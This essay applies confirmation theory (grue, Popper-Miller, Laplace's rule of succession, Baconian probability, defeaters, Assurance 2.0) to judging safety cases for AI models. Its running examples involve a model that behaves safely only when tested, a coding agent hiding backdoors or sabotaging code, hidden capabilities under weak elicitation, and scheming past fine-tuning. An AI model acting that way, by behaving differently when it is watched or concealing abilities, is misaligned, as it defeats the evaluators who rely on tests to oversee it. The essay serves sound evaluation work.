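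The philosopher Matthew Kotzen proposed a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary for support to reach D. If T is more credible after the evidence than D was before it, the evidence must have raised D's credibility, because D can never be less credible than T. In the example, a result would meet this condition only if it raised the probability of "aligned" from 0.10 to above 0.60.

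Without some such condition, evidence can raise the probability of a theory while sharply lowering that of one of its consequences. In one of Yablo and Fitelson's probability models, the theory rises from 1% to 50% and the consequence falls from 99% to 50%. They also discuss Fred Dretske's example of a zoo visitor who sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen marked "Zebra". If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. But a painted mule would look the same, so on a simple reading of the case, seeing stripes raises the probability of a painted mule as well as that of a zebra. The capable, harmful model in the table is like the painted mule, since it passes nearly as reliably as the aligned one.

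Some philosophers have defended a related inference, in which evidence for one consequence of a theory indirectly confirms another. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (2023) argues that the inference is unsound. A developer can avoid this inference by working out the likelihood ratio for the deployment claim itself.

### Irrelevant conjunction

Bayesians don't build the special consequence condition into their theory because it clashes with the idea that a true prediction confirms whatever entailed it. For example, the claim "the model passed and next year's wheat harvest will be good" entails that the model passed, so the pass would confirm it. By the special consequence condition, the pass would then confirm that the harvest will be good. The same argument would show that any evidence confirms any claim, and Earman and Salmon call a result of this kind disastrous.

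Bayesians accept that true predictions confirm a theory, which follows from Bayes' theorem, and reject the special consequence condition. They still face the problem of irrelevant conjunction, in which evidence for a theory also confirms the theory combined with an irrelevant claim.

Let T be the claim that the coding agent cannot carry out serious sabotage, and X the claim that nobody will give it new tools during its six months of use. Suppose X has a credence of 0.5 and is independent of both T and the test result. If a pass raises the credence of T from 0.3 to 0.5, it raises that of "T and X" from 0.15 to 0.25, while X stays at 0.5. A safety case that presented "T and X" as a single theory could correctly report that the evaluation confirmed the theory, even though the evaluation had no bearing on X, which the deployment claim may well need.

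A common Bayesian reply is that "T and X" at least gains less than T, 10 points against 20 in this example. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, objected that existing versions of this reply covered only theories that entail the evidence. For those theories, the smaller gain has nothing to do with irrelevance, because it holds for any addition that the theory doesn't already imply. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, count X as irrelevant if, given T, adding X doesn't change the probability of the evidence. Their version of the reply also covers theories that only make a pass likely, as most safety theories do.

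Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, point out that the problem also arises when evidence counts against a theory. If a failed evaluation lowers T from 0.3 to 0.1, it lowers "T and X" from 0.15 to 0.05. Both theories lose two thirds of their credence. But measured in percentage points, T loses 20 and "T and X" loses only 10, so the failure seems to count less against the padded theory.

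### Grue and the model that is safe only when tested

Adding an irrelevant claim like X to a theory does not change the theory's predictions about the model. But Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that a rival theory can fit all the evidence so far and contradict the original theory about everything else. He defined an object as "grue" if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date and found to be green is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The two theories disagree about the colour of every emerald first examined afterwards.

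The counterpart for AI is the theory that a model is safe when tested and harmful otherwise. Call this theory B, for bent, and let S be the theory that the model is safe throughout. Both make a pass certain, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(B)} \times \frac{1}{1}$$

Suppose S has a prior probability of 0.50 and B has 0.05. The remaining 0.45 goes to the hypothesis that the model is harmful everywhere and has an even chance of failing each test. One pass raises S to about 0.65 and B to about 0.06, so S is still ten times as probable as B. Ten passes, if the chances of failing are independent, nearly rule out the hypothesis that the model is harmful everywhere. S is then at about 0.91, and further passes of the same kind cannot raise it above that, because B has the other 0.09. For passes alone to raise S to 99.9%, S would have to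 start out at least 999 times as probable as B.

In this example, giving up the special consequence condition helps the developer. The pass confirms B, and B entails that the model will do harm in use. On Hempel's account of confirmation, which satisfies the condition, the pass would therefore confirm that the model will do harm in use. In the Bayesian calculation, a single pass lowers the probability of harm in use from 0.50 to about 0.35, because it counts against the hypothesis that the model is harmful everywhere.

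The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation reports that philosophers have had little success in ruling out contrived theories like B by allowing only theories that use natural properties. The reason it gives, taken from Colin Howson, is that water is in one physical state below 0°C and a completely different one above it, and nobody considers that unnatural. A sharp change of behaviour at a threshold therefore can't be enough to rule a theory out.

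Another approach was to derive priors from the logical form of theories, so that bent theories would get lower priors. Keynes and Carnap both tried to base degrees of support on logical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), philosophers now widely regard the core of that programme as fatally flawed, partly because it seems to give some hypotheses quite unreasonable priors.

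The prior for B therefore has to come from what people know about the subject. This is easy for emeralds, because no known mechanism would make a stone's colour depend on when someone first looked at it. A model that can tell tests from real use does have a mechanism that could make its behaviour depend on whether it is being tested, so B can't be dismissed as a mere thought experiment. Apart from the priors, only evidence to which S and B give different probabilities can separate them, such as how the model behaves when it has no sign of being tested.

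### Popper and Miller's argument

Karl Popper had argued for decades that science does not use induction. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983), he and the philosopher David Miller argued that even when evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, the increase is never inductive support.

Popper and Miller split a theory T into two parts, "T or E" and "T or not E", where E is the evidence. T is logically equivalent to the conjunction of the two. "T or E" follows from E, so learning E makes it certain. They took "T or not E" to be all of T that goes beyond the evidence, and proved that E always lowers its probability.

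The proof takes three lines. "T or not E" is false only when the model passes and T is false, so before the test

$$P(T \vee \neg E) = 1 - P(E)\,\bigl(1 - P(T \mid E)\bigr)$$

After a pass, "not E" is false, so "T or not E" can be true only if T is:

$$P(T \vee \neg E \mid E) = P(T \mid E) = 1 - \bigl(1 - P(T \mid E)\bigr)$$

Subtracting the credence before the test from the credence after it gives

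$$P(T \vee \neg E \mid E) - P(T \vee \neg E) = -\bigl(1 - P(T \mid E)\bigr)\bigl(1 - P(E)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is negative unless the pass was certain beforehand or makes T certain. In the earlier example, T guarantees a pass, T has a prior probability of 0.2, and the pass has a probability of 0.6. The pass raises the probability of T to 0.33. The probability of "T or E" rises from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.40, and the probability of "T or not E" falls from 0.6 to 0.33, a loss of 0.27. Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves 0.13, which is T's whole gain. Popper and Miller concluded that all the support in such cases is deductive and that the evidence counts against everything else in the theory. They called the argument "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of probability".

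If this argument were right, a pass could never support any claim about untested behaviour. Critics accept the algebra but mostly question whether "T or not E" is the part of T that goes beyond the evidence.

Richard Jeffrey argued that "T or not E" is not the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence. Suppose the theory T is that the model will behave safely on every task, and the evidence E is that it did so on the first hundred. The part that goes beyond the evidence would naturally be that the model will behave safely from the 101st task on. Popper and Miller instead choose the odd claim that either the model behaves safely on every task or it misbehaved on one of the first hundred. A clean record rules out the second possibility, so the probability of their claim falls. The probability of safe behaviour from the 101st task on can rise at the same time. In the earlier example, credence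 that the model would behave safely in untested cases rose even though the probability of "T or not E" fell.

Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* points out that many consequences of a theory follow only from the two parts of Popper and Miller's split together, and so belong to neither. Pythagoras' theorem is one such consequence if the theory is Euclid's geometry and the evidence refutes his parallel postulate. For the coding agent, the prediction that the testers care about, "the model will fail at the next sabotage task", is another. It follows from T, but not from "T or E" or "T or not E" alone. When critics gave such examples, Popper and Miller accepted the facts but replied that it was up to believers in induction to find a better account of what goes beyond the evidence. Some philosophers took up the challenge, but the proof still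 depends on Popper and Miller's account being right.

Isaac Levi was closer to their side and tried to improve the argument. According to *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022), he pointed out that a theory can be split in other ways, and that the change in the probability of the part beyond the evidence depends on the split. Yet each such part, combined with the evidence, gives back the same theory. Levi held that claims which are equivalent given the evidence should receive equal support from it, but their probabilities can change by different amounts. For instance, T and "T or not E" are equivalent given a pass, but the pass raises the probability of T by 0.13 and lowers that of "T or not E" by 0.27. A Bayesian can reply that both now have the same credence, 0.33, and that the changes differ only because the starting probabilities did. That seems right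 to the extent that support means a change in belief, but Levi's objection remains for anyone who takes support to mean something else.

I. J. Good found it suspicious that "T or E" follows from the evidence E even if E refutes T or has nothing to do with it. This is a good objection to treating the rise in the probability of "T or E" as deductive support for T, as the philosopher Donald Gillies did in defending Popper and Miller's argument. But Intellectual Mathematics points out that Popper and Miller don't need to treat it that way. They need only the premise that "T or not E" is the part of T that goes beyond the evidence, which is the premise Jeffrey attacked.

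Michael Redhead connected the argument to the special consequence condition. T entails "T or not E", so evidence that raises the probability of T and lowers that of "T or not E" confirms a theory and disconfirms one of its consequences. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* goes further and removes probability from the argument. Suppose that support for a theory is the sum of the support for a deductive part and an inductive part, and that the deductive part always gets at least as much support as the whole. By subtraction, the inductive part can then never get positive support, whatever "support" means. The card example already showed that some consequences of a confirmed theory gain no support or lose it. Popper and Miller found one consequence that always loses support, but their result gives no reason to think that the others do.

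A further reply, Eells's *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988), accepts the split but disputes the word "deductive". Eells compares two cases with the same logical relations between evidence and theory but different probabilities. In one, the evidence raises the theory's probability by 0.1, the sum of a gain of 0.3 for "T or E" and a loss of 0.2 for "T or not E". In the other, it lowers the theory's probability by 0.1, because the gain is only 0.1 and the loss is still 0.2. The cases differ only in the part that Popper and Miller call deductive, even though the deductive relations are identical. Eells concludes that the size of the gain is an inductive matter, since deduction either guarantees a claim or does not.

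### The next untested case

A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century shows directly that past passes can support the next one. Suppose a model has some fixed but unknown chance $r$ of behaving safely on each task, independently of the others, and that every value of $r$ from 0 to 1 is equally credible before testing. The probability of $n$ safe results in a row is then the average of $r^n$ over all those values, which is $1/(n+1)$. So the probability that the next result is safe, after $n$ safe results, is

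$$\frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

By the rule of succession, the credence that the next result will be safe is 1/2 before any tests and 11/12, or about 0.92, after ten safe results. The ten results do not entail anything about the eleventh task, so the increase in credence is support for an untested case.

Popper and Miller's theorem holds here too. Before testing, the claim "the eleventh result is safe, or one of the first ten is not" has a probability of about 0.99. After ten safe results it falls to 0.92, as the theorem requires. Popper and Miller can call the rise in the probability that the eleventh result is safe, from 0.5 to 0.92, deductive, but someone deciding whether to give the model an eleventh task should still be more confident than before.

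The rule does rely on its prior. Earman and Salmon describe three ways of spreading credence over the possible results for three objects, each of which either has some property or lacks it. Applied to three tasks, they give the following credences that the third result is safe:

| Prior | No results yet | After one safe result | After two safe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap's: equal credence in 0, 1, 2 or 3 safe results | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
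| Equal credence in each of the 8 possible sequences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Counter-inductive: less credence in uniform sequences | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 |

All three priors obey the axioms of probability. Carnap's gives the same probabilities as Laplace's rule. Someone with the equal-sequences prior learns nothing from experience, and someone with the counter-inductive prior becomes less confident with every safe result that the next case will be safe. The axioms alone therefore don't determine whether passes support untested cases.

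The prior matters even more for a long deployment. Under Laplace's assumptions, the credence that the next $m$ results are all safe is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 100 safe results, this is 0.99 for one more task, about 0.50 for the next 100 and 0.09 for the next 1,000. But Laplace's prior assigns zero credence to the theory that the model *never* misbehaves. After the same 100 results, someone who had put half of their credence on that theory and spread the other half as Laplace did would be about 99% confident that the next 1,000 results would all be safe.

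Harold Jeffreys proved more generally that anyone who starts with some credence, however small, in the theory that every result in an endless series will be safe must approach certainty that the next one will be safe as safe results accumulate. After each safe result, their new credence in the theory equals their old credence divided by the probability they had given that result. If those probabilities did not approach 1, the credence would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

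Earman and Salmon stress that this result is weak. It doesn't show how fast confidence grows, and it applies equally to grue-like properties. For example, a result could be called "bent-safe" if it is safe and comes from a test, or harmful and comes from real use. A hundred safe test results are also bent-safe, so applying Laplace's rule to bent-safety would give a probability of 101/102 that the first real task causes harm.

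Anyone who prefers the ordinary version of the rule judges that safe behaviour is exchangeable between tests and real use. Roughly, this means that the order of the cases does not affect their probability. Testers can support that judgement by drawing tasks at random from the work the model will actually do and removing anything that would mark them as tests. If the tasks are artificial, or the model can detect that someone wrote them for a test, a longer run of passes does not make up for it.

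## Assessing a safety case by eliminating reasons for doubt

In 1620, Francis Bacon dismissed "the induction that proceeds by simply listing positive instances" and wanted scientists to look for circumstances in which a generalisation might fail. In his view, the more of these it survived, the more support it had. Philosophers call this eliminative induction, supporting a claim by ruling out its rivals or the reasons to doubt it. Some safety engineers now use it to judge safety cases, and they hold that the resulting confidence has little to do with probability.

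### From Bacon to Baconian probability

Graydon (2016) traces the method's history for NASA in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. To explain heat, Bacon listed hot things such as the rays of the summer sun, similar things that are not hot, such as moonlight, and things that are hotter at some times than at others. Whatever explains heat must be present in the hot things, absent from those that are not hot, and rise and fall with the heat, so Bacon could eliminate any candidate that failed one of these conditions.

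In 1843 John Stuart Mill turned comparisons of this kind into rules. One of these, the method of difference, applies when two situations differ in a single circumstance and the phenomenon occurs in only one of them. That circumstance is then the phenomenon's cause, its effect or a necessary part of its cause. To use the rule, one has to know that the two situations are alike in every other relevant respect.

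In the 1970s the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave Bacon's approach a formal structure. One of his examples is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and tested whether bees would return to it. Bees that returned might have been following a smell or a shape instead of the colour, so he varied those as well.

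In Cohen's scheme, researchers list the circumstances that have overturned generalisations in their field, starting with the most destructive. Test 1 varies the first circumstance on the list, test 2 varies the first two together, and so on up to test $n$. A generalisation that survives as far as test $i$ gets a grade, called its Baconian probability, of $i|n$ (read "$i$ out of $n$").

One example is the generalisation that the coding agent fails at sabotage tasks. In test 1, evaluators might train the agent on human demonstrations. In test 2 they might also give it new tools, and in test 3 they might reword the instructions as well. If the agent still fails after the training but succeeds once it also has the tools, the generalisation has a grade of 1|3.

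More trials under the same conditions would not improve Cohen's grade. Repeating a test can reveal that an earlier result was a mistake, but it cannot show that the generalisation holds under different conditions. By Laplace's rule, in contrast, going from 100 safe results to 1,000 raises the credence that the next one will be safe from 0.990 to 0.999.

Testers need both kinds of information. Suppose a developer claims that its model fails at 98% of sabotage tasks of a certain type. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around that figure. A higher grade requires evidence that the sample represents the whole type, such as the same failure rate in other programming languages and larger codebases.

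### Defeaters in a safety case

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied this approach to safety cases for systems that rely on software. Instead of Cohen's circumstances, they list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from that evidence to the claim.

They illustrate the three kinds of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a reason the conclusion is false, such as Tweety being a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason the premise is false, such as Tweety being a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the conclusion even though the premise is true, such as Tweety being a very young bird of a species that flies.

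Their main example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues find six doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, or may cover too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions of use. In the example, the engineers can remove all but the last two doubts, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

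Goodenough and colleagues insist that 4|6 is neither a fraction nor the probability that the markings are unambiguous, and that a successful test result means nothing until someone explains which doubt it removes. This sounds stricter than the Bayesian account, on which a pass supports a claim whenever a pass is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, although Hawthorne maintains that Bayesian inference is itself eliminative. On either account, a developer who cannot name a doubt that an evaluation would remove probably has little reason to run it.

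### An inability claim, doubt by doubt

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent cannot hide a working backdoor (a secret way into a system) in the code it writes. The evidence is that the agent failed at all 50 proxy tasks in an evaluation. The step from evidence to claim is the rule that a model which fails at these tasks cannot do the real thing. A short list of defeaters might look like this:

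| Reason for doubt | Kind | Evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has already seen the model hide a backdoor | Rebutting | A search of outside testers' reports and the developer's own logs finds no such case |
| The scoring script records successes as failures | Undermining | The script recognises backdoors that experts planted, and experts who re-mark the transcripts agree with it |
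| The testers ran a different version of the model | Undermining | Records show that the tested and released versions are identical |
| Weak elicitation: the model could do it with better training or prompts | Undercutting | The model still fails after training on human demonstrations, and the same training restores the skill in a model that was taught to hide it |
| Unrepresentative tasks: they are harder than the real job, or need other skills | Undercutting | People who can hide backdoors in real code also succeed at the tasks |
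| Missing tools: the model will have more help in use than it had in the test | Undercutting | The model fails again with every tool it will have in use |

Running another 50 tasks of the same type would remove none of these doubts. Most of the evidence in the right-hand column concerns the quality of the original evaluation and comes from outside it.

The difficulty of the tasks deserves particular suspicion, because failure on harder tasks is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) list defeaters for a similar argument, that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They warn that confirmation bias could lead a developer to choose proxy tasks that are less likely to draw out a dangerous ability. In one of their examples, the developer notices that a task is particularly difficult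 and replaces it with an easier one.

Evidence that removes one doubt usually raises others. Training on demonstrations deals with weak elicitation only if the training works, which is why the table requires a second model that was taught to hide the skill. But a skill that a model was taught to hide may not resemble one that a model hides without being taught to. Goodenough and colleagues accept that this could go on forever. In their method, the team stops when it judges that no further doubt is credible.

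A developer can also respond to a doubt by changing the claim or the system. If the developer doesn't have time to test the agent with every tool, it can restrict the agent to the tools it had in the test. This removes the doubt about missing tools without any new evidence about the model, but it narrows the deployment claim and raises a new doubt about whether people will keep to the restriction.

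### Why eliminated doubts do not add up

Suppose the team removes every doubt in the table except the one about missing tools. Confidence in the claim is then 5|6, but Graydon argues that Cohen's theory provides no basis for treating this as a good score.

Cohen's grades are ordinal. They show which of two generalisations has more support but not how much more, and the gap between 1|6 and 2|6 may be much larger than the gap between 4|6 and 5|6. Grades can be compared because the tests come in a fixed order and each one includes all the tests before it, so a generalisation with a grade of 4 has passed every test passed by one with a grade of 3. Goodenough and colleagues dropped both conditions. Their $i$ is the number of doubts the team has removed, in any order.

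Cohen had considered and rejected a plain count, because some circumstances are far more likely than others to overturn a generalisation. Whether birds are mating probably matters more to claims about their plumage than the temperature does. Graydon makes the same point about safety cases with two possible doubts about a software test. One is that the engineers tested the wrong version, and the other is that random memory errors corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Removing either doubt gives the same score, 1|2, but anyone would rather remove the first.

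The count also depends on how finely the team divides its doubts. In the table, "a different version of the model" could become three doubts, about the model's weights, standing instructions and settings. If the same records rule out all three, 5|6 becomes 7|8 without any new evidence or any dishonesty. Graydon cites an example from Goodenough and colleagues in which the same software test results yield 1|2 or 3|4, depending on which units of the program the analyst counts.

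Goodenough and colleagues were aware of the problem. They describe the denominator as "not so interesting" and tell readers to look at the doubts that remain, which is sound advice but means ignoring the score. Graydon describes a proposal by other researchers that instead uses the numbers of removed and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a beta distribution, the type of curve that Laplace's assumptions give for an unknown chance after a run of tests. This treats every removed doubt as one more favourable instance, which is the practice Bacon objected to.

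Graydon allows that if developers agreed on an ordered list of doubts for a particular type of inference, they could at least compare two safety cases by how far down the list each one gets. A company could then say that the inability claim for this year's model has more support than the claim for last year's, but not whether that support is enough for a release. Graydon knew of no study showing that the plain count is useful in practice, and he recommended calling it something other than Baconian probability.

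### What confidence can mean

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is the most developed attempt to turn this definition into a standard for accepting a safety case.

The standard for this approach is indefeasibility, a concept from the theory of knowledge. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) introduces it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her justification is not indefeasible, because learning that the clock had stopped would undermine it. Similarly, a developer might conclude that a model is incapable because a faulty scoring script marks every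 attempt as a failure. If the model really is incapable, the developer is also right only by luck.

A belief is indefeasible when no new information would overturn it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, this requires the people behind a safety case to have dealt with every doubt they know of, and to be sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always remain. These are acceptable if the team knows about them, has examined them and has made a conscious decision to live with them. (The framework also weighs individual pieces of evidence with measures from Bayesian confirmation theory.)

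Assurance 2.0 gives no partial credit for a score of 5|6. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a claim as "unsupported" while any doubt about it is unresolved, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. If the developer has one doubt left about missing tools, the case does not support a release until the team refutes that doubt, changes the case, or justifies the doubt as a tolerable risk.

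Bloomfield and colleagues argue that even a claim judged indefeasible can be given a probability, which represents how much to trust that judgement. People make the judgement, often relying on an analysis of hazards that nobody can declare perfect. Bloomfield and colleagues first decide whether an argument is sound and only then ask how confident to be. Their default method adds up the doubts about each part of the case, which is the same calculation that gave the minimum credence for D earlier.

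The doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a small, seven-component fragment of their cyberattack case and needed to be 99.3% confident in every component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. Meeting the 0.1% limit on harm that Clymer and colleagues mention would require about 99.99% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for judgements about uncertain future events. They add that a case could do better if several different arguments supported the same claim, since one might hold where another failed.

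They also tried to make the inputs less subjective by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to estimate how likely each doubt was to be well founded. The copies answered in rounds, each time given a summary of the previous round, until their estimates roughly agreed. Most doubts were rated between 62% and 73% likely to be well founded, but the doubt that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning was rated at 19%. The estimates varied by only a few percentage points when the researchers repeated the procedure. This shows that the procedure is consistent, but not that its estimates are accurate, since 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

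There is one respect in which confidence from a good argument can do more than any number of tests. Let $p$ be the probability that a system has no fault that could cause a given harm, and $q$ the probability that a system with such a fault causes the harm on a single use. If uses are independent, Rushby gives the probability that the system survives $n$ uses as

$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.001$, this probability is about 0.94 for 1,000 uses and 0.90 for 10,000. It never falls below $p$, however long the system runs. Rushby uses the formula to explain why aircraft certification works. A successful type of airliner may make a hundred million flights or more. The manufacturer might make a thousand test flights before certification, which is far too few to justify confidence by themselves, so most of the confidence has to come from the argument that the design is free of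 critical faults.

An inability claim could play the same role for an AI model, because a model that cannot sabotage code will not do so however many tasks it performs, as long as it stays unable. But a $p$ of 0.9 still leaves up to a 10% chance of harm. Rushby notes that if regulators certify ten aircraft types at that level, they should expect one of them to have a fault.

People who use defeaters disagree about whether finding and removing a doubt should leave them more confident than before they thought of it, or only as confident. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. The answer probably depends on whether the person already had the doubt. Someone who suspected that the agent might do better with other tools should gain confidence when it fails with them too. If a reviewer has to raise the subject, the person should lose confidence at that point, and the agent's failure with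 the other tools may only restore it.

### Doubts that nobody has thought of

An argument by elimination has two premises. The first is that either the claim is true or one of the listed doubts is well founded. The second is that none of them is. Together they imply that the claim is true. All the work on individual defeaters supports the second premise. The first depends on the list being complete, and Goodenough makes completeness part of the method by requiring an eliminative argument to identify "all sources of doubt". Even if the team conclusively removed every listed doubt, the claim could still be false for a reason not on the list.

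Lists of reasons for doubt tend to be incomplete even for simple systems. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the claim that a newly installed electric light is in order, on the grounds that its bulb, switch and wiring are in order. They then point out that this list misses the possibility that the parts may work now but fail soon.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly made the mistake of accepting their most fundamental theories because these were the only survivors among the explanations they had considered. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. The history of science contains many explanations that nobody had thought of at the time, that fitted the available evidence just as well, and that later scientists came to accept. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in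 the reproductive organs and shape the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

Bayesians face this problem as the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that every hypothesis anyone has stated is false. Stanford thought elimination reliable where people have good reason to believe they have covered the possibilities, as a mechanic usually does when a car won't start. Its reliability in a safety case therefore depends on whether assessors have good reason to believe they have covered the ways an AI model could be unsafe. They may instead have missed some, as theorists of heredity missed possible explanations.

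There is a good case for heredity. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that traditional safety engineering assumes well-defined operating conditions, while AI systems increasingly work in open settings that nobody can fully specify. These settings change over time and contain conditions that designers did not know about, and perhaps could not have known about. The paper's main example is a car's emergency braking system, which has only one job, so a coding agent has far more ways to go wrong. Unlike a car, the agent may also think of a route to sabotage that nobody on the safety team has considered.

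Engineers have three main answers to this problem, and each has some force.

One way to make a list of doubts more complete is to search for hazards systematically, so that the list doesn't depend on what happens to come to mind. Bloomfield and Rushby require any argument that works through a list to include a separate claim that the list is complete, with its own evidence. This lets reviewers see the doubt about completeness, but somebody still has to find the evidence. Aviation's software guidelines set out 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Rushby reported in 2017 that nobody had traced an accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development. He added that some had involved flawed requirements, which a different set of guidelines covers. Elimination therefore seems to have worked very well for the faults on the list.

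Another answer is to bring in people who want the safety case to fail. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team attack its own argument first, followed by other colleagues and then outsiders. They report that an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

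When BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other machines, built a safety case by eliminative induction, it similarly uncovered more than twenty problems that it had previously missed. For example, when programmers had to revise code after a review, a new automated analysis of the revised version was not always published. Some programmers had been uneasy about this but had no way to report such a minor worry.

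The QNX result is good evidence that looking for doubts finds real problems, but weaker evidence that it finds all of them. The company's earlier safety cases had missed all twenty, and we can infer little from the number found about how many remain. Barrett and colleagues compare developers and challengers to the defence and prosecution in a trial, whose opposite biases roughly cancel out. But both sides can still overlook the same problem. In Stanford's examples, whole generations of scientists failed to think of the same alternatives to their theories, even though many were rivals with good reason to find fault with one another.

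The remaining answer is to record the doubts that are left. *Assurance 2.0* calls for a record of every residual doubt and the decision about it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* goes further and calls for decision-makers to keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters. Such records help people see which claims a new doubt affects, but they cannot include doubts that nobody has had.

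A team still cannot verify that a belief is indefeasible. Rushby says that no new evidence should be able to change an indefeasible belief or, more realistically, that we cannot imagine any that would. Stanford's argument is about the gap between having no such evidence to find and being unable to imagine any. For a system like the electric light, the gap is small. When a team runs out of doubts about a model that its own developers only partly understand, this reflects both the model and the limits of the team's imagination, and the team can't easily tell how much it reflects each.

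### How practitioners gain confidence

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases and similar documents for real systems, most often in the car, aviation and defence industries. The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in this work.

All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a numerical method to a real system, and 13 viewed such methods negatively. They distrusted the inputs and the formulas and worried that managers would trust the output too much. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". One participant, however, found Bayesian methods useful because experts find it easier to correct a starting estimate than to produce one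 from nothing.

The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite Diemert as someone who has applied eliminative argumentation to real systems. The figure of 12 out of 19 may therefore overstate how common defeaters are among safety engineers generally. The industries in the study did not include AI development, where safety cases are much newer.

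Participants who had used defeaters generally valued them, but they described problems that match the theoretical ones. A team can often reword an ordinary claim as a doubt it has already removed, which makes the case look better tested than it is. Some participants worried that leaving resolved doubts in the final document would invite criticism from readers who did not know the method. The search for defeaters also has no criteria for when it is complete, unlike established techniques for analysing equipment failures.

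Reviews have the same difficulty, though it is less visible, because they also end when people stop finding problems. One participant thought the industry already trusted peer review too much. Fourteen of the 19 participants had used the results of a confidence assessment to communicate with managers, regulators and other stakeholders, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy the system.

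## Whether Bayesian confirmation is itself a form of elimination

Hawthorne has argued since 1993 that Bayesian reasoning is a form of elimination. On his account, a hypothesis becomes highly probable only as its rivals become improbable, so anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem is eliminating rivals by degrees. Safety engineers who work with defeaters also reason by elimination, but they tend to see their method as an alternative to probability.

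### Elimination by degrees

Take a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Let H be the one of interest, $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ its stated rivals, and K the catch-all hypothesis. After evidence E, the odds against H are a sum with one term for each rival:

$$\frac{P(\neg H \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \sum_i \frac{P(E \mid R_i)}{P(E \mid H)} \cdot \frac{P(R_i)}{P(H)} \; + \; \frac{P(E \mid K)}{P(E \mid H)} \cdot \frac{P(K)}{P(H)}$$

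The credence in H after the evidence is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum that has one term for each rival hypothesis. Each term is the ratio of the rival's prior probability to H's, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the rival to its probability under H. The credence in H approaches 1 only if every term approaches 0. In traditional elimination, the evidence contradicts a rival, so its term drops to 0. Bayes' theorem also covers rivals that the evidence only makes less credible. If the evidence was a tenth as probable under a rival as under H, the rival's probability relative to H falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

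Some of this is arithmetic, since credences add up to 1 and one can't rise unless others fall. Hawthorne's more interesting point is a theorem about what happens as testing continues. Suppose H is true, and each test has some outcome that the rival rules out and that H gives a probability of at least $\delta$. The chance that $m$ tests refute the rival is then at least $1 - (1-\delta)^m$. With $\delta = 0.05$, sixty tests give a chance of about 95%. Credence in a rival that rules nothing out will also very probably shrink towards 0, provided the tests keep discriminating between it and H. None of this depends on the priors. The exception is a rival that gives every outcome the same probability as H does, such as the hypothesis that the model is safe only when tested.

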